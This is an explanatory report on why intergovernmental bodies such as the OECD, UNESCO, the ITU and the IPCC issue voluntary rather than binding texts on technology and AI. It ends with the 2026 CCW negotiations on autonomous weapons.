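# Why intergovernmental technology bodies retreat from binding outputs to voluntary reports

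## What makes an international commitment binding

Intergovernmental organisations have states as members. Those that deal with science and technology include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. These organisations influence policy mostly through recommendations, declarations and reports, which states can ignore without breaking the law.

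Governments can spend years bargaining over texts that are not legally binding. From 1973 to 1975, thirty-five states negotiated the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War settlement on borders, trade and human rights in Europe, and then specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. At the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, governments adopted a statement on forests whose title begins "Non-Legally Binding".

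A commitment is binding if it creates a legal obligation under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it, and voluntary if it creates at most a political expectation. Some voluntary outputs are a retreat, because governments set out to write a treaty and settled for less. Others were voluntary by design, because the mandate (the text that sets up a body or negotiation and fixes what it may produce) never included a power to bind.

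### Consent, and the forms an output can take

There is no world legislature to make international law. Shelton (2008), in *Soft Law*, describes a largely consensual system in which states make the rules that govern them through procedures they have agreed to treat as law-making. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, is the closest thing to an official list of those procedures. It directs the judges mainly to treaties and to custom, meaning practice that states follow because they regard it as law.

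A state's consent to a treaty is easy to see. The state signs the treaty and then usually ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature. Ratification binds the state to perform the treaty in good faith, even if its domestic law conflicts. If it breaks the treaty, it owes reparation to the states it has injured, and they may retaliate in proportion.

An organisation can also bind its members by decision, but only if they agreed to this in advance in its charter. The UN Security Council has that power under Article 25 of the UN Charter, and Shelton counts it among the few international bodies that do. The General Assembly may study, discuss and recommend. When it calls a text a "declaration" it signals solemnity, and a 1962 memorandum by the UN's lawyers reserved the word for "rare occasions", but the text is still a recommendation. The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises set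 out expected conduct in some detail, but the governments behind them did not intend to create any legal duty.

An assessment, such as an IPCC report, is even less like a treaty. Experts write it to tell governments what is known, and it contains no promise that a state could keep or break. A company's pledge to test its products is a promise, but not one made by a state. Treaties rarely impose duties directly on anyone but states, and the pledge is not an agreement under international law, though it may have legal effects in the company's home country.

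The difficult cases are agreements between states that look like treaties but may not be. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works to codify international law, took up this question in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions in 2026. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that the test is the intention of the participants. A clause declaring the text not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be legally bound. The members rejected plain "sufficient" because the rest of a document can contradict such a clause, for instance by providing for the settlement of disputes. The document's label does not decide the matter either. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty.

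In his *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025), the International Law Commission's rapporteur on the subject, states that one obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty. But Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reports that a member raised the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an African agreement on maritime crime that is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. Forteau had held that such a provision turns the whole text into a treaty, but he now proposes to address these exceptions in the commentary.

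### Obligation, precision and delegation

Knowing that a text is binding tells a reader little about how much it demands, or who decides whether a state has met the demand. The standard scheme for describing this comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They break the legal character of a commitment into three properties:

- **Obligation:** the rule legally binds the parties, so that international law governs how others may judge and answer their conduct.
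- **Precision:** the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation:** the parties have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

In the scheme's shorthand, a capital letter marks a high level of a property, a small letter a moderate level and a dash a low level, so [O,P,D] stands for hard law in the full sense.

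Legal obligation, precision, and the delegation of authority to interpret and apply a commitment can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and detailed, but its parties delegated little authority to apply it. The Helsinki Final Act is fairly precise but has no legal force and delegates little authority. The early competition rules of the European Economic Community were binding but vague, and they developed into a rich body of law because the European courts had authority to fill in the details. Vagueness has a different effect where no such court exists, because the states subject to the rule usually interpret it themselves.

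### One clause, softened four times

A negotiator might propose this rule for artificial intelligence: "developers shall test models above a stated capability before release, subject to inspection". It needs revision before it can go into a treaty. The duty has to fall on states, which then regulate their developers. "A stated capability" is precise only if the parties write down the threshold. "Inspection" could mean anything from a confidential visit to a formal ruling, and the rule earns a capital D only if inspectors can rule on breaches. The first row of the table gives the revised rule, and each row below weakens it by one more concession. The comparisons in the last column draw on examples from Abbott and colleagues.

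| Wording | Code | Comparable text |
|---|---|---|
| Each state shall ensure that developers test every model above the capability level in the annex before release; treaty inspectors may examine the tests and rule on breaches. | [O,P,D] | WTO agreement on intellectual property |
| The same duty and annex, but no inspectors. | [O,P,–] | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
| Each state shall ensure that developers of advanced models carry out appropriate testing. | [O,–,–] | Vienna ozone convention (1985) |
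| Each state shall endeavour, with due regard to its circumstances, to promote appropriate testing. | [o,–,–] | The "endeavor" clause in the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty |
| Participants encourage developers to test advanced models appropriately. This text is not legally binding. | [–,–,–] | Group of Seven (G7) commitments |

Every version down to "shall endeavour" is still a treaty clause. Weakening the text while keeping the binding form is dilution, and only the bottom row is a retreat. That last step gives up little, because a government could ratify the "endeavour" clause and do next to nothing, and a breach would be hard to prove.

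The negotiators could also have given up the binding form first, keeping the annex and the inspectors but replacing "shall" with "should" and adding a non-binding clause. The result would be roughly [–,P,d], the profile of Agenda 21, the detailed action plan that governments adopted at Rio without legal force, with a UN commission to monitor it. The d is lowercase because court-like authority almost never accompanies a low level of obligation, so the inspectors would probably only observe and report. Even so, this voluntary text might lead to more testing than the treaty that asks for "appropriate" efforts.

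None of the three letters measures how strict a rule is. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave stringency out of their definition, because a declaration and a treaty can have identical content. They also warn against equating precision with constraint. If drivers usually travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten less than usual, "drive slowly" will slow them more than a limit of 55. Similarly, if the parties to the testing rule set the threshold above the capability of every model that anyone plans to build, they have an [O,P,D] treaty under which nobody tests anything. Such a treaty lacks depth, the degree to which a commitment requires a state or company to do something it would not have done anyway.

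### Binding, enforced and effective

A rule can be binding even if no one can enforce it. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties gave almost no authority to any third party, and each may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Trade law has stronger enforcement, though the WTO cannot compel a losing state to comply. It can authorise the injured state to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions of equivalent value.

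States also enforce commitments that are not legally binding. A government may cut off aid or recall its ambassador because another state broke a treaty or a political promise, and Shelton notes that an observer cannot always tell which. In 1983 Michel Virally, rapporteur of the Institute of International Law, a scholarly association, concluded that when a state breaks a "purely political commitment", the state it harms may use any lawful means to end or offset the harm. He added that a state that has made such a commitment can no longer dismiss requests to honour it as interference in its internal affairs. The Institute's members disagreed too much to adopt their own text and only reproduced his conclusions, which therefore count as informed opinion rather than settled law.

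*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule causes the behaviour. A driver who always travels at 50 complies with a limit of 55, but the limit has no effect on him. High compliance with a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the treaty works. Conversely, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding, yet a number of states later wrote it into their constitutions. This is good evidence that it affected law, but weaker evidence that it affected how governments treat people.

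Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal form changes behaviour by itself, with content and enforcement held equal. Their only evidence is indirect, which is that states choose the form so carefully that they evidently believe it matters. States often choose the weaker form, for reasons that include cost, uncertainty and the protection of sovereignty.

### The quarrel over "soft law"

Lawyers and political scientists often call voluntary texts "soft law", though some of them dislike the term. Shelton calls it a misnomer for non-binding instruments and thinks it better suited to vague treaty clauses, although she uses it in the broad sense for convenience. The international lawyer Jan Klabbers argues that law cannot be more or less binding, so the concept is logically flawed. He later argued that it also does harm by giving administrators a smokescreen for exercising power. The French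 jurist Prosper Weil warned in 1983 that grading norms by strength could destabilise international law as a whole.

Scholars on the opposing side argue that even binding agreements are weak. The political scientist Charles Lipson called the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole", though scholars of his school accept that a state using it still signals how serious it is and risks more damage to its reputation if it backs out. More sociological scholars object to sorting texts by formal properties at all, because it distracts from how rules operate in practice.

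Shaffer and Pollack attribute much of the dispute over whether bindingness is a matter of degree to the different perspectives of judges and negotiators. A judge interpreting an existing text must decide whether it binds, and for that purpose there is no middle category. A negotiator drafting a new text can weaken a commitment in several ways, so she sees a continuum. Shaffer and Pollack side with the negotiator and adopt a definition under which soft law begins as soon as an arrangement weakens on obligation, precision or delegation.

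That definition suits their subject, how states play different instruments off against one another, but it is a poor fit for the study of retreat. Under it, the treaty clause about "appropriate testing" and the non-binding text with a detailed annex are both soft law, although governments accepted a legal duty in the first and declined one in the second. The terms "binding" and "voluntary" distinguish the two cases, and the three letters can then record how much the drafters conceded in each.

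## What the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and the IPCC were set up to issue

The OECD, UNESCO and the ITU have had the power to issue binding rules since they were founded. They still use it, though mostly on subjects such as seed certificates, stolen antiquities and radio frequencies, and none of them has used it on AI. The IPCC never had this power. The founding texts therefore do not support the idea that governments created the four bodies to make rules and later backed away.

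Only a comparison of an earlier text with a later one from the same body or negotiation can show retreat or dilution. A body has an unused power if its charter lets it bind states but it rarely does so. Rare use alone is not evidence that the body retreated.

A body with the power to bind its members can open a negotiation whose mandate allows only a recommendation. In that case, the body is classified by its charter and the text by the narrower mandate.

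### The OECD's Decisions and Recommendations

The OECD succeeded the organisation that had run Marshall Plan cooperation in Europe. Twenty states signed its Convention in December 1960. Article 5 allows the organisation to take decisions, make recommendations, and enter into agreements with its members, other states and international organisations. Its decisions, "except as otherwise provided, shall be binding on all the Members".

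The OECD's power to issue binding Decisions is limited. Its Council, where every member has a seat, acts by mutual agreement. A member that abstains does not block a Decision but is not bound by it, and a member that votes in favour is bound only once it has completed its own constitutional procedures.

The difference between the two forms matters to national judges. Tax judges, for example, have to decide how much weight to give the OECD's commentary on tax treaties, which rests only on a Council recommendation. Pijl (2012) presented Article 5 to a meeting of tax judges and pointed out that parliaments approve treaties but mostly do not approve the commentary.

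The OECD sorts its instruments into five categories. Decisions and international agreements are binding. Recommendations are not binding, but they carry an expectation that governments "will do their best to implement them". The other two are declarations, which ministers usually adopt at the end of a meeting, and a mixed group of arrangements and understandings.

The OECD (2025) counted 270 instruments in force in June 2025, out of around 500 since its creation, and described the vast majority as not legally binding. The recent flow of texts gives a better idea of the split. Between May 2024 and June 2025 the organisation adopted or revised fifteen instruments:

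| Type | Adopted or revised | Of which new |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (one from the committee of aid donors) | 9 | 4 |
| Decisions | 4 | 0 |
| Declarations | 1 | 1 |
| Arrangements | 1 | 0 |

The four Decisions concerned seed certification, fruit and vegetable inspection, tractor testing and waste shipment. The OECD (2024) list for the previous year has six more new instruments: four declarations, a Recommendation and a tax convention, which binds the states that ratify it. So the OECD produced eleven new instruments in two years, of which one was binding and none was a Decision.

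OECD Decisions remain in use where a rule is of little use unless every country can rely on it. Under a 1981 Decision on chemicals, a member must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its standards of good laboratory practice. A company can then test a chemical once instead of once per country. The OECD estimates that this saves about €309 million a year.

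The waste Decision, which lets members trade recyclable waste under a simplified common procedure, is a clear case of dilution. When the parties to the Basel Convention, the global treaty on hazardous waste, changed their rules on electronic waste, OECD members could not agree on how to adapt the Decision. In 2024 they adopted an amendment, which the OECD lists as a "technical update", that lets each member apply its own controls to electronic waste as long as it reports them to the OECD's secretariat. The Decision is as binding as before, but for electronic waste it now contains little more than this duty to notify.

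The best evidence for a wider retreat is a change in what Decisions are about. In 1971 and 1972 the OECD Council issued Decisions on oil stockpiles and on sharing oil among European members in an emergency, and in 1974 it created the International Energy Agency by Decision. None of the Decisions from 2023 to 2025 is as significant. But a few texts about oil are a small sample, and they do not show that members ever wanted a Decision and settled for less. The OECD's best-known failure to agree on binding rules involved a treaty, the investment agreement that negotiators abandoned in 1998.

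OECD members have also deliberately written detailed rules that have no legal force. Since 1978 an arrangement on export credits, which the OECD calls a "gentlemen's agreement", has limited the financing terms that governments may offer to foreign buyers of their exports. Its eleven participants, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, update it regularly.

Member governments seem content with non-binding standards. An outside evaluation in 2023 credited the OECD's "consensus-based and non-binding standards" with adding to its reputation. The OECD also reports a high level of implementation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the governments themselves. In the year to May 2024, OECD committees reviewed nine Recommendations and found in every case that governments had made significant efforts. The OECD has clearer leverage over countries that want to join, which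 undergo a technical evaluation against every OECD legal instrument, binding or not.

### The OECD's AI Principles

The Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually known as the AI Principles, began in 2018, when the OECD's digital policy committee asked a group of experts to work out principles for trustworthy AI. Nothing in the request suggested a Decision. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental document on AI and counts all 38 OECD members and eight other countries among its adherents.

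The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to challenge results that harm them.
- Systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle".
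- The organisations and individuals behind a system should be accountable for its proper functioning.

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, support shared resources such as data and computing, adopt policies that allow trustworthy AI to develop, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

As the technology changed, the Council updated the text's definition of an AI system in 2023 and amended several of the principles in May 2024. The safety principle now provides for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Other additions concern false information and environmental sustainability.

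The Recommendation is low on obligation, precision and delegation. It sets no threshold for "undue harm", and no outside body has authority to rule that a system causes it. A government could adhere to the Recommendation without changing anything. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that the lack of legal duty limits the practical effect of such texts. That is plausible, but their study analysed the wording of thirteen documents and did not measure what states or companies did in response.

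The AI Principles fit the OECD's general practice on technology. In June 2025 its committees were preparing Recommendations on AI in the labour market, quantum technologies and synthetic biology.

### UNESCO's two kinds of text

Article IV of UNESCO's Constitution, which governments adopted in 1945, requires the General Conference to distinguish between recommendations and international conventions. Every member state has a vote in the Conference, which can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention. UNESCO then submits the convention to governments, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

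UNESCO has regularly used its power to adopt conventions, including those on illicit trade in cultural property (1970), world heritage (1972), doping in sport (2005) and the recognition of higher education qualifications (2019). On the ethics of science, it has usually issued non-binding texts, including declarations on the human genome (1997) and bioethics (2005) and recommendations on open science (2021) and neurotechnology (2025).

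UNESCO handled the ethics of AI in the same way. In November 2019 the General Conference decided that UNESCO should prepare an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". A group of experts wrote a first draft in 2020, governments negotiated over it in 2021, and the General Conference adopted it that November. The member states had thus ruled out a convention before drafting began, so the text was always meant to be voluntary.

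The two-thirds rule probably had little to do with that choice, since UNESCO's 193 members adopted the Recommendation by consensus, though two thirds might not have backed a treaty with the same content. Ratification was the larger obstacle, because a convention would have taken years to enter into force and would have bound only the states that ratified it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, wrote a binding convention on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, eighteen countries and the European Union had signed it and none had ratified it.

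They also describe the UNESCO text as the only one on AI to rest on a consensus among all recognised countries, which is an overstatement because the United States was not a member from the end of 2018 until 2023. The country with most of the leading AI companies therefore had no vote on it.

UNESCO's Recommendation is longer and more specific than the OECD's. It sets out four values and ten principles and applies them in eleven policy areas, including data, health, education and the environment. It states that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that states should introduce assessments of how AI systems affect human rights. The text uses "should" throughout, and the General Conference recommended that states apply it "on a voluntary basis".

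A UNESCO recommendation does create some legal duties under the organization's Constitution. Article IV requires each member to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities, such as its legislature, within a year of the end of the session that adopted it. Article VIII requires members to report to UNESCO on the action they have taken, and UNESCO collects these reports in rounds, usually every four years. Members must therefore report on a recommendation but need not follow it, and a government can meet the reporting duty by stating that it has taken no action.

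### The ITU's regulations and technical standards

Of the four bodies, the ITU most clearly began as a rule-maker. Twenty European states founded its predecessor in Paris in 1865 through a treaty on telegraph traffic, with detailed regulations attached. Article 4 of the current ITU Constitution makes two sets of regulations binding on every member state.

The Radio Regulations divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites, and set procedures for registering satellite networks so that they do not interfere with one another. World conferences revise them every three or four years. Under Article 54 of the ITU Constitution, a government that has not stated its position within 36 months of a revision's entry into force counts as having consented. States accept this because a government that ignores the frequency plan disrupts its neighbours' signals and can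 expect the same in return.

The International Telecommunication Regulations of 1988 contain general principles for international telephone and data traffic. An attempt to extend them at Dubai in 2012 split the membership, and the ITU has not settled their future since. They are much thinner than the Radio Regulations and leave technical detail to the ITU's Recommendations. Under Article 1, states should comply with those Recommendations "to the greatest extent practicable", but a Recommendation does not gain the Regulations' legal status by being mentioned in them.

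In the ITU, a Recommendation is a technical standard for engineers, whereas in the OECD it is a political commitment by governments and in UNESCO it is a policy text that governments must report on. The ITU has more than 4,000 Recommendations in force, including the H.264 standard for compressing video. They are binding only if a national law incorporates them, but manufacturers follow many of them because equipment that cannot connect to other equipment does not sell. One that the ITU approved in January 2026, Q.4081, covers the monitoring of AI systems that manage telecom networks but does not regulate which AI systems companies may build. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* describes the standard as addressing performance, reliability and long-term accuracy.

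### What the Doha conference decided on AI

The ITU's highest decision-making body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. It can amend the Constitution and Convention, which are treaties, or adopt resolutions, which mainly direct the ITU's own work. It has dealt with AI by resolution.

The text in force before the 2026 conference was the ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which delegates adopted in Bucharest. It says the ITU "should, within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI in telecommunications. It gives the Secretary-General six instructions, including to coordinate with other UN agencies and to report every year, but only "invites" member states to act, for example by sharing their experiences and contributing to studies. The ITU's *Report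 on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) shows how light the follow-up was. The Secretary-General reported to the ITU Council on AI activities under headings such as skills and standards, and the Council was asked only to note the document.

In September 2026 an ITU policy forum in Nassau adopted five texts intended to help governments agree before Doha. IT-Online (2026) describes them as non-binding Opinions.

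Governments sent the Doha conference six proposals for changing Resolution 214. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article that the consultant Anthony Rutkowski published a week before the opening, calls five of them modest. Those five came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam. The sixth came from the United States, which had been among the governments that proposed the resolution in 2022. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected such regulation at the UN General Assembly in September and announced the change to "super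 intelligence" in the same speech.

The ITU conference closed on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which record its results. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that delegates agreed by consensus to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient networks, and to help developing countries build skills. These priorities determine the ITU's work programme for the next four years but do not oblige any state to regulate AI.

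It is harder to tell how far the United States got its way. The ITU's public summary still uses the term "AI" rather than the new vocabulary. The agreed priorities omit AI governance, regulation and ethics, as the United States had wanted, but so did the operative part of the 2022 resolution. Comparing the old and new wording of Resolution 214 would settle the matter, but the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

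Governments also disagreed about the binding side of the ITU's work. Some proposed reopening the International Telecommunication Regulations, and others wanted to end the review of them. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, opposed new treaty talks because of the divisions of 2012. According to CircleID, the ITU's closing announcement does not detail how delegates resolved the question.

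### The IPCC's 1988 mandate

The IPCC is the simplest of the four to classify because its mandate included no power to set targets or adopt rules. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December in resolution 43/53. Its task was to provide internationally coordinated scientific assessments of the size, timing and effects of climate change, along with realistic strategies for responding to it. The Panel's governing principles later added that its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy".

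The same resolution contained the closest thing to a binding aim in the IPCC's past. The General Assembly asked for recommendations on several subjects, including "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". The Panel's first report, in 1990, made suggestions for such a convention, but the General Assembly had asked only for advice on a treaty that others would negotiate. In December 1990 it gave the negotiations to a separate committee of governments, which completed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992.

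The IPCC contributed to a binding treaty but had no power to make one. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, but approval does not commit them to act.

### The four bodies compared

| Body | Power to bind | Use of that power | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Council Decisions, except on members that abstain; treaties for states that ratify them | Decisions on chemicals, waste and farm trade; no new Decision from June 2023 to June 2025 | Unused power in technology policy; dilution on electronic waste; AI Principles voluntary by design |
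| UNESCO | Conventions, by a two-thirds vote, for states that ratify them | Regular use on heritage, doping and qualifications; rarely on the ethics of science | Power in use outside technology; AI Recommendation voluntary by design |
| ITU | Radio Regulations and International Telecommunication Regulations | Regular use on radio; no agreement on telecommunications since 2012 | Power in use on radio; AI resolutions voluntary by design |
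| IPCC | None | None | Voluntary by design |

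## Consensus rules and the least willing state

A body's power to bind its members is of little use unless they can agree on a text. Most intergovernmental bodies adopt texts by consensus, meaning a text passes if no participant formally objects. A common explanation for voluntary outputs is that, because any state can block a text under this rule, the state that wants the least decides how strong the text can be.

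### The argument and a worked example

The argument has four premises:

1. Every participant can block the text.
2. Each participant has a limit, the strictest rule that it would rather have than no rule, and it blocks anything stricter.
3. The more ambitious participants would rather have a weak rule than none.
4. Participants judge the rule by itself, and nobody offers money or concessions on other subjects in return for agreement.

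When states decide by consensus, any of them can block a rule, so they adopt one exactly as strict as the least willing state will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the Northeast Atlantic. He limited the law to negotiations in which states consider a measure only on its merits.

Suppose five states are negotiating a safety rule whose strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 10. The strictest rules they will accept are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9, respectively. Under consensus they adopt a rule at 1, because the least willing state blocks anything higher. If three votes are enough, the states with limits of 6, 8 and 9 can adopt a rule at 6. But a majority cannot make a state ratify a treaty, so the states with limits of 1 and 4 leave.

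Whether the majority has gained anything depends on how much of the technology the two states that left hold. A rough measure of a rule's effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of the technology held by the states that accept it.

| Outcome | Strictness | Technology covered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five adopt the weakest text | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Three adopt a rule at 6; the leavers hold 80% | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
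| Three adopt a rule at 6; the leavers hold 90% | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Four adopt a rule at 4; the only leaver holds 50% | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| All five adopt a rule at 4, after a concession to the least willing state | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |

The majority's rule does better than the consensus rule only while the states that leave hold less than five-sixths of the technology. A smaller split may work better than a large one, and paying the reluctant state may work better than either, which is why Underdal's restriction matters.

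The measure is crude. It overrates a partial treaty if one careless owner of a technology can harm everyone, and underrates one if outsiders start to follow the rule to keep customers or avoid criticism. It also gives the consensus text a score of 1 even if the least willing state would accept only what it was already doing, in which case the rule has no depth.

The four premises imply that the text will be weak, but not that it will be non-binding, since a treaty can also be weak. A state that dislikes the content of a rule will press to dilute it, whereas a state that dislikes being bound may accept detailed content in a voluntary document. Consensus therefore explains why the least willing state gets its way, but only the record of a negotiation can show whether that state wanted a voluntary text instead of a binding one.

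### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening, are unusually well documented. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

The parties took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

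The group's Dutch chair drafted these elements in a "rolling text", which delegates revised at each session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a note that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule so that they can trade one point for another. It also lets a state withdraw its acceptance of a paragraph later, so it can use its veto at any stage.

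Support for moving to negotiations grew, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, and a year later more than 70 held that view. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, summarises the measures, which include keeping weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and being able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, complained that the experts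 had only restated general principles and had agreed on no prohibitions. It said a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support but was left out of the final text.

This fits the argument closely, and the CCW has failed this way before. According to the official record of the 2006 Review Conference, Austria complained that governments had failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines after five years of intensive work. The most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

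Yet the parties agreed on that protocol under the same consensus practice, as they did on a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. Consensus can therefore produce binding law, except when an objecting state has a large stake in the weapon. Few states had much to lose from a ban on blinding lasers.

### What each side wanted in November 2026

The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to write a new one. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) reported in October that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible, circulated a compromise under which states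 would still negotiate a protocol but would have until 2028 to finish the draft (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States responded with a working paper of 4 November in favour of a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could apply such a text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

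Russia went further and resisted any negotiations. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the conference on its opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

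Several European governments pushed for a treaty. Three of the seven sponsors were European Union members, and Norway had asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats.

Three counts describe the majority, and they measure different things:

- **163 states** voted on 29 October, in the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China.
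- **130 states** have signalled support for a new treaty at some point, by a campaigners' tally that Løvold cites.
- **98 states** supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one halfway through the Review Conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The 163 votes are the most reliable figure because governments cast them on the record, but they are weak evidence of support for a treaty. The resolution asked for an "instrument" without specifying a binding one, and the General Assembly includes states that have not joined the CCW. The figure of 98 is more relevant to the question before the conference, though it combines states that wanted a treaty with states that would only have accepted one.

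### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The parties adopted a mandate in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. It differs from each of the main proposals:

| Text | Task | Legal status | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
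| United States, 4 November | Draft an instrument | Voluntary | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate, 21 November | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Open; the experts are to recommend one | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The drafting took place behind closed doors, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's draft. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new version offered a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

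Overnight the majority made one concession after another. By Løvold's account, it replaced the protocol with an instrument that would mix binding and voluntary provisions, though still with a "presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations.

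Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of his account is hearsay from people who were in the room. But the beginning and end of his account match the published documents. He also shows that the word "protocol" was dropped before the word "negotiate", which a comparison of the first and last drafts would miss. Even after the majority had given up a guaranteed treaty, Russia refused to describe the work as negotiation.

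Accounts differ on who was to blame. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while the Swiss report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents. The conference's final document does not identify the states that objected. Both accounts can be right, because either state alone could have blocked a treaty mandate. Russia would accept less than the United States, which had itself proposed that the experts draft an instrument.

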